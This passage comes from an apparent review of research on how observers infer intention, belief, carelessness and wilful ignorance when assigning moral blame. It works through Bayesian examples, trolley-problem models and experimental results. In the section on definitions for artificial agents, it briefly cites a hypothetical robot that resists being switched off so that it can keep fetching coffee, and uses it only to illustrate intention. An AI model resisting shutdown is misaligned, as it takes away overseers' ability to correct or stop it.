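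Participants seemed to add the factors up, so they gave Jenny a little blame for a burn she neither wanted nor expected. Cushman had expected the factors to interact, as in an older account of blame that requires an agent to both intend a harm and cause it.

Desire also affected judgments about as much when the agent expected no harm as when she expected it. This fits poorly with one of Cushman's own examples. He says that someone who serves a guest a cake hoping it is poisonous, but without believing at all that it is, has done nothing wrong. The equivalent in the coffee case is a Grace who hates her colleague and kills him by accident. These results suggest that people would judge her more harshly than a kind Grace who made the same mistake.

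Desire can raise blame even when it makes no difference to what the agent does. Young and Waytz describe a study in which hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank, who has been having an affair with Bill's wife, and threaten to kill everyone if he refuses. In one version Bill wants Frank dead, and in another Bill has forgiven Frank and is horrified. Bill shoots Frank in both versions, but participants held him more responsible and thought the killing more wrong when he wanted Frank dead.

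### When the outcome is evidence of carelessness

In an example Cushman gives, Hal and Peter both drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, when Cushman was writing, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter could expect between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when people take an agent's mind into account, including work by Kneer and Machery (2019) on why worse outcomes bring more blame. Participants in that work inferred that an agent had been more careless when the harm was severe, and carelessness is a ground for blame. They also wanted a harsher penalty for severe harm even after the analysis controlled for how careless they thought the agent was.

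An observer who doesn't know how careful someone was can reasonably learn something from the outcome. Suppose that one person in ten who makes coffee at the factory is careless. A careless person poisons somebody once in 100 rounds of coffee, and a careful one once in 1,000. Bayes' rule in the form of odds gives

P(careless | harm) / P(careful | harm) = [P(careless) / P(careful)] × [P(harm | careless) / P(harm | careful)]

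After a poisoning, the odds of carelessness are 1/9 × 10, or about 1.1, so news of the poisoning raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to 53%. News that nobody was hurt barely changes it, because careless people usually cause no harm either. An observer who blames the person behind a fatal round more than the person behind a harmless one may therefore be reasoning correctly, even if he knows of no other difference between them.

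The inference depends on the last ratio, which is 10 here because carelessness makes a poisoning ten times as likely. The ratio shrinks as the observer learns more about what the agent did. Suppose he knows that Grace read a clear "sugar" label on a jar beside the coffee, and that the powder looked and smelled normal. Whether the jar held poison then depended on whoever filled it, so the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing more from the death about how careful she was.

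If an observer who has been told what Grace believed still concludes from the death that she was careless, he is making a hindsight error. He is judging her belief using information that she got only when her co-worker collapsed. Young and Waytz report a result that looks like this error. Participants thought Grace's false belief was less reasonable when it led to a bad outcome than when it led to a neutral one. Her belief was false in both cases, so its falsity can't explain the difference. If she had the same evidence in both, her belief was equally reasonable, and the participants were wrong to rate it differently. They could be right if the poison gave some warning, such as a smell, that a careful person would have noticed.

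The same applies to severity. The worse outcome is evidence of worse driving if Peter hit the girl because he was going faster and slid farther than Hal, but not if the two men were equally drunk and equally out of control and the only difference was that she was in the road. Short stories rarely give such details, so participants who infer extra carelessness are probably relying partly on sensible inference and partly on hindsight. To separate the two, researchers would have to tell participants exactly what the agent saw and checked, and then vary only the outcome.

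A less charitable explanation is that a bad outcome upsets people, they want to condemn someone, and they adjust their view of the agent's mind to fit. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study by Alicke in which a driver causes an accident while speeding home. Participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to a driver hurrying to hide cocaine than to one hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Someone who keeps cocaine might take more risks in general, so a different prior could justify part of this gap. A better objection, from Kupfer and colleagues, is that people who want to condemn someone should also rate the act as more wrong when it turns out badly, and in Cushman's results they hardly do.

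### When the outcome counts directly

Kneer and Machery's other result, that the penalty was still stiffer after controlling for perceived carelessness, is harder to interpret. Rating scales measure perceived carelessness imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect could be due to carelessness that the ratings didn't capture.

Cushman's third experiment gives firmer evidence that blame can change while the observer's view of the agent's mind stays the same. He replaced the stories in which no harm occurred with ones in which the harm happened some other way. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. Jenny's beliefs, desires and actions are the same as before. Yet people blamed someone who meant to cause harm much less when the harm happened some other way than when it did not happen at all. Whether the agent caused the harm now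 explained 56% of the variation in blame, and belief's share fell to 25%. For wrongness, belief still explained 64% and causation only 6%.

Cushman explains this with two processes. In one, people start from the act and ask what the agent believed and wanted. In the other, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. When nobody gets hurt, there is no cause to look for, so they judge Jenny by her intentions alone. When the other piece of metal burns her partner, they find a cause other than Jenny.

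This affects how far researchers can use blame to study mental-state inference. A participant who gives one agent a 3 for blame and another a 5 may think the second was more likely to have meant harm, or was more careless, or may just be responding to the damage. Ratings of wrongness follow belief and desire more closely, though researchers can't tell from them how much each contributed in a particular case.

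In his 2015 review, Cushman suggests that punishment serves to teach others to change their behavior, and that punishing people for outcomes may suit this purpose. Someone who accepts that argument could punish Grace for a death while being certain it was an accident, and more evidence about what she thought would not change their mind.

### Evidence from the brain

Researchers most often connect the use of beliefs in moral judgement with the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ), a brain area above and behind the right ear. Young and colleagues found that it was active during all four kinds of story and most active for failed attempts, where the agent causes no harm but people condemn her for what she believed.

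A higher level of activity in the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ) doesn't show that the region distinguishes accidents from intended harm. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* describes experiments that looked at the spatial pattern of activity instead. The pattern differed between stories of accidental and intended harm, and people with a larger difference forgave accidents more readily. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, had also linked forgiveness of accidents to brain activity. According to Young and Waytz, people with a stronger RTPJ response were more forgiving.

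The pattern experiments found no such difference in autistic adults, who also did not adjust blame according to intent. Kupfer and colleagues add that autistic people can judge by intent, much as others do, when the story makes the mental state very prominent. So someone who lacks the pattern may still be able to use the information.

Stimulation studies test whether the RTPJ affects judgement or is merely active at the same time, and their results conflict. Magnetic pulses that disrupt the region made people more lenient towards failed attempts but had no reliable effect on accidents. In another study, an electrical current meant to increase its activity made people more lenient towards accidents but not failed attempts. Leloup and colleagues applied a current meant to reduce its activity. At low strength, the current made judgements of accidents slightly harsher, with borderline statistical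 reliability, while at higher strength it made them clearly milder. However, participants rated blame in the low-strength experiment and punishment in the higher-strength one. The region seems to matter, but it is not clear what it contributes.

### Who takes the belief into account, and when

Cushman's participants were volunteers on a website, and people elsewhere may weigh a stated belief differently. Kupfer and colleagues report that Barrett and co-workers (2016) compared ten communities and found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. But the importance of intentions also varied by scenario within every society, and Barrett and Saxe later warned against dividing the world into cultures that consider minds and those that don't.

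People may infer intentions even when they give them little weight in their judgments. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and disputes there tend to focus on what someone did and what resulted. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, when someone is accused of deserting a cattle raid, people explicitly discuss possible motives, such as cowardice, before anyone punishes the accused. Two observers could agree that a death was 95% likely to be an accident and still disagree about whether an accident calls for compensation or revenge, and the cross-cultural results are about that disagreement.

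The same person's judgments also vary. Adults whose attention is divided condemn accidents more harshly, but Kupfer and colleagues report that they can still tell the harm was accidental and that they judge failed attempts no differently. Adults over about 60 also judge accidents more harshly and infer more negligence. In an American study, when strong partisans learned that a violation was accidental or that the person had a good reason for it, they reduced their blame less if the person belonged to the other political side.

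Kupfer and colleagues doubt the suggestion from earlier research that intent matters less for some kinds of wrong. Cushman's 2015 review gives the example that people mostly excuse someone who accidentally serves a guest something she is allergic to, but mostly don't excuse someone who accidentally sleeps with a long-lost sister. In more recent studies, some of them Kupfer's own, people who received equally clear information about intent used it as much when judging disgusting acts as when judging harmful ones, including in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

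Courts differ from one another much as individuals do. Anglo-American criminal law generally punishes intended harm more than recklessness and recklessness more than negligence, and usually does not punish accidents. But a false belief is not always a defence. Kupfer and colleagues cite an English case from 1970, *R v Lipman*, in which a man took LSD and killed his partner while believing that he was fighting snakes. He was guilty because he had brought the mistake on himself. In negligence cases, the court usually asks what a reasonable person would have done, so even a learner driver may have to meet the standard of a qualified one. Under that test, Grace's actual belief would matter less than what she could have found out.

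Kupfer and colleagues propose an explanation for this variation: people consider mental states when the benefits, such as knowing whom to trust, outweigh the effort and social risk. The idea fits the results well, partly because almost any pattern of judgments will fit if researchers estimate the benefits, effort and risk only after seeing the judgments. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have directly tested one of its predictions, that people see a wrongdoer's state of mind differently depending on their relationship with that person.

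### When nobody states the belief

A narrator who says that Grace thinks the powder is sugar can't be wrong. Outside a story, the claim may come from Grace herself, who would have a strong reason to make it even if she had meant to kill.

In the coffee calculation, priors for hostility of 2% and 20% led to opposite verdicts on the pour from the toxic jar. Suppose two observers with those priors would both rate Grace's blame at 2 out of 7 if she made an honest mistake and 7 if she was hostile and knew the jar was toxic. If each considers only those two explanations and weights the ratings by how probable each explanation seems, the first gives her about 3.4 and the second about 6.1. If a study had told them what she believed, they would have given the same rating.

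People seem to infer beliefs that a story leaves out, and Young and Waytz cite brain-imaging evidence that they do so spontaneously when making moral judgements. This evidence doesn't show whether the inferences are correct. Kupfer and colleagues point out that most experiments use simple stories, cartoons or puppets, while the signs of what a real wrongdoer was thinking are often subtle and ambiguous, so they expect mental states to influence judgements even less outside the laboratory.

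A better test would show people the jar, the label and the pour without saying what Grace thought, and ask them what she believed before asking how much to blame her. The researchers would also need a real person who had been in her position and whose information they had controlled, as Pöppel and Kopp controlled what people could see in their mazes. Half of the observers could learn that the co-worker died and half that he was fine. If the first half were more likely to say that she knew, and were wrong more often, the researchers could measure how far a bad outcome distorts people's inferences about what she believed.

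## Harm that was foreseen but not wanted

Suppose an investigator proves that Grace knew the jar held poison. This rules out an honest mistake, but the harm may still have been a side effect if she only wanted to get rid of the powder before the inspector arrived. Given that she knew, the probability of a hostile goal in the coffee calculation was 91%, but that calculation assumed nobody would be indifferent to the harm. If another 2% of people in her place would be indifferent, and as likely to pour as a poisoner, the probability of a hostile goal falls to 48%.

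More evidence about what Grace believed can't show whether she meant to kill or was indifferent to the death, so the observer has to work out what part the death played in her plan.

### Taking one outcome out of the plan

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) represent a decision as an influence diagram, a network whose nodes stand for the agent's choices, the states of the world and the utilities, and whose arrows show which nodes depend on which others. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, and the model computes the best outcome she can foresee from it.

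She foresees all of that outcome but intends only part of it. To find that part, the model deletes some nodes and plans again. If the best plan changes, and deleting only some of those nodes would not have changed it, she intended what the deleted nodes represent.

The main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each life counts for one unit, throwing the switch for −0.1, and leaving it alone for 0.

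- With everything in place, throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9, so she throws it.
- Without the man on the side track, it is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. She still throws it, so his death is a side effect.
- Without the five, it is worth −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. She leaves the switch alone, so she intended to save them.

In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, so a diverted trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the man and stops. If the model deletes his death but leaves the collision, she still throws the switch. If it deletes the collision, she doesn't, because throwing the switch would no longer save anyone. So she intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend him to die. Earlier research had found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in this version, although the same number of people live and die.

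The loop also exposes a weakness in the calculation. Suppose Grace needs her colleague in hospital while the auditors visit. She intends to make him ill but not to kill him, and since she wants the illness as a means, she has a hostile goal. But she could claim that she intended only for him to swallow the powder, and that the illness was a side effect. The calculation can't settle whether the illness was a means or a side effect, because someone has to decide beforehand which events get separate nodes.

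A plan can also include steps that come after the act an observer sees. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track with one person on the main line, five on a side line, and an empty branch off the side line with its own switch. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but she can then throw the second and save everyone. The model attributes both steps to her as soon as she takes the first. The researchers expected people to find her act permissible, but did not collect ratings for this case. It resembles the case in which Grace tips poison into a spare cup and means to wash it, where a witness could easily mistake her for a poisoner.

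### Hank and his brother

An observer seldom knows the agent's utilities, so the model infers them along with the intention:

P(intention, desires, norm | act) ∝ P(act | intention) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(desires, norm)

The norm is the agent's rule about whether loved ones' lives count for more than strangers'. The program draws desires and a norm from the prior, computes what an agent with them would do, and keeps the draw only if that matches the observed act. An explanation's share of the kept draws is an estimate of its probability.

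To test the model, the researchers asked 100 people online about Hank, who throws a switch in 11 arrangements of the tracks. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants judged whether the act was permissible, whether Hank acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted in order to save those on the main track. When the brother was on one of the tracks, they also judged whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

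When Hank sacrificed two strangers to save a third, people mostly thought the act impermissible and were more likely to infer that he wanted to kill. When he sacrificed them to save his brother, people found the act more acceptable and inferred that he put loved ones first. So when another desire could explain the two deaths, they were weaker evidence that he wanted to kill.

The model predicts permissibility from the chance that Hank intended harm (weight 0.8) and the number of lives saved (weight 0.2). The part based on intention drops steeply, from 0.80 when the chance of intended harm is 10% to 0.20 when it is 50%.

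Across all the questions, the model's correlation with people's average answers was 0.97. A version with three of its five main parameters reached 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on arrangements that weren't used to fit the model. Hank always knew who was on the tracks, so the experiment shows that people can separate a goal from a side effect when the agent's beliefs are true. It doesn't test how well they do this when they must also judge whether he was mistaken.

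### A definition for artificial agents

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) wanted a definition of intention that also applies to machine-learning systems. They test for intention by supposing that an outcome is guaranteed, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suppose that it is removed. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the same outcome.

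In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not burn the garage if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. By the same test, a poisoner intends her colleague's death, because she would have no need to pour the powder if she learned that the colleague was about to die of something else. The Grace who fears the inspector does not intend the death, because she would still need to get rid of the powder.

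Under the definition, an agent also intends the steps necessary to reach its goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were guaranteed to keep running.

Ward and colleagues give two versions of the definition, one based on the agent's own model of the world and one based on its behaviour. They prove that the two agree if the agent is robustly optimal (roughly, it keeps choosing well when circumstances change) and adapts only to gain utility. People do not always meet these conditions. A flustered or short-sighted person may carry on after her reason for acting has gone, and an observer who relied on her behaviour would misread her intention.

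### Two questions to ask about Grace

These definitions suggest a test that separates mistaken, indifferent and hostile agents. It consists of two questions:

- **The truth question:** would she still have acted if she had been told what the act would do?
- **The no-harm question:** would she still have acted if she had known that the harm would not follow?

A mistaken agent stops when she learns that her action will cause harm. An indifferent agent continues whether or not she expects harm. A hostile agent continues when she knows the action will cause harm, but stops or changes course if she learns that it won't. A test for hostility has to change what the agent believes as well as the facts, because a poisoner would still pour if someone had secretly replaced the poison with chalk.

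The table applies the test to five versions of Grace, with illustrative utilities. Pouring lowers her utility by 1 because of the effort and risk. The other gain is the value of sweet coffee if she thinks the powder is sugar, or of getting rid of the powder if she knows it is poison.

| Grace | Other gain | Value to her of the death | If told it is poison | If told he won't be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
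| Thinks it is sugar, wishes him well | 2 | −1,000 | Stops | Pours |
| Knows, wants rid of the powder | 5 | −1 | Pours | Pours |
| Knows, wants him dead | 0 | 5 | Pours | Stops |
| Thinks it is sugar, wants him dead | 2 | 5 | Pours | Pours |
| Knows, wants him dead and wants rid of the powder | 5 | 5 | Pours | Pours |

The test identifies the well-meaning Grace and the simple poisoner, but three quite different women pour in both cases.

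A woman who hates her colleague kills him by accident. She wanted the death but did not expect it, so she fits none of the usual categories. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They conclude that Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Asking what someone would have done if she had known the truth can't establish that she did know it, so the observer needs separate evidence of what she believed.

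The woman in the last row has two reasons to pour the powder away, either of which would be enough. She would still pour it away if it were harmless, so the no-harm question makes her look indifferent to the death. Bill, whom hijackers forced to shoot a man he already wanted dead, was in the same position. The definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues correctly counts both results as intended, because her plan changes if the death and the inspector are both deleted, but not if only one is. An observer can reach the same conclusion by asking whether she would have poured the powder away if the death had been the only result. She would have, but the woman who only wanted to get rid of the powder would not.

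"Indifferent" can also be too harsh a word. Someone who throws the switch to save five people acts whether or not the man on the side track will die, even if his death horrifies her. The act shows only that she minded the harm less than she valued the rest of the result:

how much she minds the harm < what else she gains − what the act costs her

The rescuer accepts a death to save five lives, so she may still mind it a great deal, but Grace accepts one only to avoid an awkward inspection, so she can't have minded much. We can infer more about someone from her accepting a death when the benefit is smaller.

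Researchers can sometimes get the answers for an AI agent by rerunning it with one fact changed. Nobody can rerun Grace's morning, but a similar change sometimes happens in ordinary life. If the colleague leaves his coffee and goes to lunch, a poisoner may follow him and put the powder in his soup, while someone who only wanted an empty jar has no reason to.

### Effort as evidence of desire

An agent who goes to great trouble to cause harm probably wanted it badly. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, used this idea to predict people's moral judgements of moving figures. Their scenes contain an agent, a patient and a fireball that hurts only the patient and that only the agent can see. In some scenes the agent pushes the patient into the fireball.

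An early version of the model takes the agent's utility to be the reward from an outcome minus the effort the actions require. An agent who exerts 10 units of effort to burn the patient must value the burn at 10 units or more. Sosa and colleagues therefore make moral condemnation proportional to the total force the agent used to bring about the harm. The published model also accounts for how much the agent's action contributed to the outcome.

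They compared it with an account in which what people see directly determines what they condemn. Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012), in *Moral Kinematics*, had found that people judge it worse to act on a victim directly than to act on the harmful object, and worse to set an object moving than to redirect one that is already moving.

In Sosa and colleagues' first experiment, 46 people compared 11 pairs of scenes. They judged the scene in which the agent made more effort to be worse 79% of the time. In the second, 41 people made moral judgements of 17 scenes, and another 42 rated the agent's effort.

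| What the model uses | Correlation with moral judgements | People it described best |
|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | 0.90 | 11 |
| Causal role | 0.80 | 2 |
| Rated effort and causal role | 0.91 | 9 |
| Eight visible features, such as distance and contact | 0.97 | 18 |

A baseline that predicted the same rating for every scene best described the one remaining person. The model based on visible features had the highest correlation, but it used nine parameters, while the combined model used three. When the researchers estimated how well each would predict new judgements, the two were indistinguishable. One feature alone, whether the agent moved, correlated at 0.92 with the moral judgements, so this experiment is weak evidence that people inferred a desire. A third experiment, with 209 people after exclusions, is better evidence because the combination of effort and causal role predicted judgements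 of responsibility clearly better than the visible features did.

Effort is less helpful for telling indifference from hostility. The model counts only effort directed at the harm, so an observer must already know what the effort was for. If Grace crossed the factory to find a cup, she might have wanted that particular man to drink from it, or she might have needed the nearest container. Pouring also takes almost no effort, and an easy act is weak evidence of how much anyone wanted its result.

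### Whether the agent made a difference

*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) combined intention with another counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had not been there. In the paper's animations, a red figure has limited time to reach a star, and a blue figure can move boxes to clear red's path or block it.

The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning. It then removes blue, simulates red's journey many times, and counts how often the result changes. The two parts add up to a prediction of responsibility:

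responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × difference made

In the first experiment, red ignores blue's intentions. In the second, red tries to infer them, and blue can exploit this by picking up a box as if to help and then leaving it in the way. Separate groups judged blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, and how responsible blue was. The table shows how well each combination of factors matched the average responsibility ratings.

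| Factors | Red ignores blue's intentions | Red infers blue's intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | – |
| Visible features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Blue tries to block red in two scenes, but in only one of them red would have reached the star if blue had not interfered. People held blue more responsible in that scene. Effort predicted people's judgments less well than intention did, because blue can work equally hard to help or to hinder.

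These correlations come from using some people's ratings of intention and of how much difference the action made to predict other people's ratings of responsibility. The computed intentions and counterfactuals also correlated well with people's ratings of intention and difference made, at 0.93 and 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.94 and 0.88 in the second. These figures are for average ratings, and individuals differed. In the second experiment, the combined model best described only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility, and most of the others fitted a model with just one of the two factors.

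In a third experiment, blue and red met twice, and red always failed the second time. People who saw both meetings rated red's responsibility at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 44.0 among those who saw only the second. They apparently expected red to have learned whether blue was a helper or a hinderer. So observers can also blame a victim for a mistaken belief if they think the victim should have corrected it.

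Wu and colleagues studied hindering rather than injury, though they expect counterfactuals to matter for both. A larger gap here is that blue's only goals concern whether red succeeds and how helpful blue looks. Blue never blocks the path as a side effect of needing the box for something else. The experiments therefore don't show how much responsibility people would assign to an agent who foresaw the harm and accepted it without wanting it.

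### What people assume about side effects

When an act has both a good and a bad effect, an observer needs an expectation about which one the agent wanted. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose in *Presumed Innocent?* that people have a good-intention prior, which means they assume the agent intended the good effect and not the bad one unless they have evidence otherwise.

They gave 180 adults the story with five people on the main track and one on the side track, and analysed the answers of 169. One group read nothing about the agent's intention, another read that he meant to save the five, and the rest read that he meant to kill the one.

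| What the story said about his aim | Said he acted to save the five | Judged the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 60 | 72% |
| To save the five | 53 of 54 | 78% |
| To kill the one | 18 of 55 | 49% |

People who knew nothing about his aim gave almost the same answers as those who knew it was good. In the last group, who were told that he did not act to save the five, a third still said that he did.

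Levine and colleagues point out that people may have inferred Hank's aim from the numbers on the tracks, since someone who wanted deaths could have left the switch alone and watched five people die. So they designed a second experiment with one person on the main track and five on the side track. Hank's case supports their view, since people were more likely to say that he acted to save than to kill in every arrangement, including the one where he killed five strangers to save one.

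Participants in the first experiment had to choose whether the agent acted to save the five or to kill the one. They would give the same answer for an agent who wanted to save the five and didn't care about the one as for an agent who grieved for him. The good-intention prior makes people slower to infer a hostile goal, but these answers don't show whether people also assume that the agent cared about the victim.

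People judge an agent more harshly when a story states that the agent did not care. In Knobe's 2003 study, *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme. Most participants (82%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

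In both versions the chairman wants profit and would start the programme even if it had no side effect, so by the two definitions of intention above, he intends neither the harm nor the help. The gap seems more likely to arise because the word "intentionally" itself depends partly on whether the result is bad than because people infer different desires. The harm arguably reveals more about him, since he went ahead despite a reason to stop, but that can't easily explain so large a gap when both stories state his indifference outright.

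The wording of a question therefore matters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether Hank acted *in order to* kill, a question about his goal. A witness who says that Grace poisoned her colleague *intentionally* may mean only that she knew about the harm and went ahead. The law sometimes uses this broader sense too. Ward and colleagues note that its concept of indirect intent includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

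When an agent benefits from someone else's loss, observers also have to judge how far selfishness and malice each motivated the act. Barnby, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Reduction in Social Learning and Increased Policy Uncertainty about Harmful Intent Is Associated with Pre-existing Paranoid Beliefs*. Participants played a game in which a partner either shared some money equally or kept it all. After each decision, participants rated separately how far self-interest and a wish to harm them had motivated the partner. The researchers modelled these ratings as Bayesian updating about both motives.

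Learning that someone acted out of greed can make it less likely that he also wanted to cause harm. For example, suppose an observer gives her partner a 50% chance of being greedy and, independently, a 10% chance of wanting to harm her. He keeps the money with probability 0.9 if either is true and 0.2 if neither is. When he keeps it, the probability that he wanted to harm her rises from 10% to about 15%. If she then learns that he is greedy, it falls back to 10%, because greed already explains what he did. If she instead learns that he isn't greedy, it rises to about 33%.

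Barnby and colleagues found that people with more paranoid beliefs were more uncertain about how their partners would act, and relied less on a partner's past behaviour when judging harmful intent. Someone who gives less weight to a partner's long record of fair dealing will find it harder to recognise that an ordinary selfish act wasn't meant to harm them.

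## What the agent checked beforehand and how it reacted afterwards

When a harmful act fits several explanations, an observer can look at what the agent did before and after it. Grace could have read the label before she poured, or asked someone what was in the jar. What she checked is evidence of how sure she was and how much her colleague's safety mattered to her. When he collapsed, she may have screamed or carried on with the tour, and her reaction is evidence of what she had expected and wanted.

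### When a careful person would check

Suppose Grace is unsure whether the powder is dangerous and puts the probability at p. She gains g by pouring it and loses w if it hurts her colleague. She can find out for sure whether it is dangerous, but she loses c by doing so.

- Pouring without checking is worth g − pw.
- Checking first is worth (1 − p)g − c, because she then pours only if the powder is safe.

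Checking is the better choice when

w > g + c/p

If she pours without checking and is choosing sensibly, w must be below that figure. The table shows how far below when g is 2.

| Probability she gives to danger | Reading the label (c = 0.1): w is below | Walking to the storeroom to ask (c = 1): w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 102 |
| 0.001 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.0001 | 1,002 | 10,002 |

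Carelessness proves indifference only if the agent suspected danger. If Grace thought there was a one-in-ten chance of poison and still didn't walk to the storeroom, she valued his life at less than six cups of sweetened coffee. If she thought the chance was one in a thousand, we learn only that w was below 1,002. Even the well-meaning Grace in the earlier examples, for whom his death was a loss of 1,000, would have skipped the walk.

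She could also have left the jar alone, which is worth 0. This option matters when checking takes a long time. If asking about the powder would take all afternoon (c = 5) and p is 0.1, the formula puts w below 52. But if w had been above g/p, or 20, she would have gone without sugar, so pouring shows that w was below 20. The time needed to check is therefore a weaker excuse than the formula alone suggests.

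An observer rarely knows p and has to infer it along with w. Suppose one person in ten is indifferent to a colleague's safety and, independently, one in ten suspects the powder is poisonous. Everyone skips the check 90% of the time, except people who care and suspect poison, who skip it 5% of the time. If the observer knows that Grace suspected poison, her failure to check raises the probability that she is indifferent from 10% to 67%. If he doesn't know whether she did, that probability rises only to 11%, and the probability that she suspected poison falls from 10% to under 2%, because most people who suspect poison would check.

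### What people infer from wilful ignorance

*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews how people judge wilful ignorance, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge. One of its examples is a 2018 congressional hearing about Cambridge Analytica, a company that had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted that Facebook should have been aware of the breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called its failure "willful blindness". In most of the studies the paper reviews, people blame wilfully ignorant agents less than agents who knew, but more than agents who were ignorant by accident.

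Part of the reason is that people doubt that wilfully ignorant agents were really ignorant. They think these agents knew more about their part in a crime than other ignorant agents did, and more strongly expected a bad outcome. Even children judge that someone who turns down information that was easy to get must already have known it.

The children's inference is sound if the check takes little effort, the agent wants the answer, and she realises that there is something to check. Someone like that skips the check only because she has already made up her mind, but she may be wrong. If Grace has taken sugar from the same jar every day for a year, she won't read the label, and neither will a poisoner who filled the jar herself. Skipping the check shows that Grace was sure, but an observer who concludes that she *knew* what was in the jar is also assuming that she was right. If she didn't care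 whether the powder was safe, she might have skipped the check without being sure.

Adults infer that an avoider suspected something, even though skipping the check made suspicion less likely in the calculation above. The inferences differ because an avoider refuses to find out, while Grace only failed to look. Suppose the storeman starts to tell Grace what is in the jar and she stops him. Someone with no suspicions might do that one time in 100, because she is in a hurry. Someone who suspects the truth and wants to be able to deny it might do it 30 times in 100. If the prior probability that Grace suspected danger is 10%, her refusal raises it to 77%. Experimenters usually describe an agent who had a chance to find out and chose not to take it, so their participants have more reason to infer suspicion than someone who knows only that Grace didn't look.

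People also infer what an avoider would have done with the information. In one study that Kirfel and colleagues describe, a chief executive launches a harmful product without knowing about the harm. Participants thought he was more likely to have launched it even if he had known when he had chosen not to find out. When the researchers stated what he would have done had he known, his choice to remain ignorant had less effect on how much participants blamed him. Some legal theorists hold that an avoider is as culpable as someone who knew only if she would still have acted had she known.

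The reasoning behind this is that information is useful only when it could change a decision, so someone who avoids it presumably wouldn't have changed hers. There is evidence that this isn't true of everyone. According to Kirfel and colleagues, people choose more selfishly in money games when they can avoid learning what the other player will get, which suggests that knowing would have restrained some of them. They also cite Epperson and Gerster, who found that people who preferred to avoid information about intensive farming practices were particularly responsive to it. Such people may avoid the information because it would make them stop what they are doing.

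The inequality can represent them if w depends on what the agent knows. Suppose Grace would lose 500 if she knowingly killed her colleague, but only 5 if she could tell herself she hadn't known. With p at 0.1 and c at 1, pouring without checking is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her and checking first is worth 0.8, so she doesn't check. Yet if someone told her the powder was poison, she would put the jar down. She therefore gives the same answer to the truth question as someone who made an honest mistake, although she stayed ignorant to protect herself.

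Finally, people draw conclusions about the agent's character. Kirfel and colleagues report that participants expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal when given money to divide, and unsuspecting ones to share it fairly. They expected stealing if the defendant had suspected a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. This agrees with the inequality, where p is the agent's own estimate, so a groundless suspicion counts as much as a well-founded one.

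### Effort and suspicion as excuses

Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, tested whether people consider how much trouble it would have been to check and how likely checking was to matter. In one of their stories, Rose, who is late for the dentist, parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities. She doesn't know it is reserved and doesn't check. Philip can't park there and misses his therapy session. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that Rose was responsible.

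In the first study, about 150 people read three such stories. They rated agents as much more responsible if the agents had passed up an easy chance to find out about the harm than if they had no such chance. Agents who knew about the harm got slightly higher ratings than the wilfully ignorant ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found a clearer gap because they asked about culpability.

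The second study, with 452 participants, compared reasons for not knowing. People assigned the most responsibility to agents who didn't want to know, less to those who wanted to check but couldn't, and least to those who checked and got a wrong answer. The middle ranking makes sense because someone who can't check can still decide not to act. The more an agent seemed to care about finding out, the less responsible people thought she was (correlation of −0.68).

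The remaining two studies varied c and p separately. People assigned less responsibility when finding out took a lot of effort, with the odds of a lower rating about 1.9 times as high as when it was easy. When the agent had thought harm improbable rather than probable, the ratings moved in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

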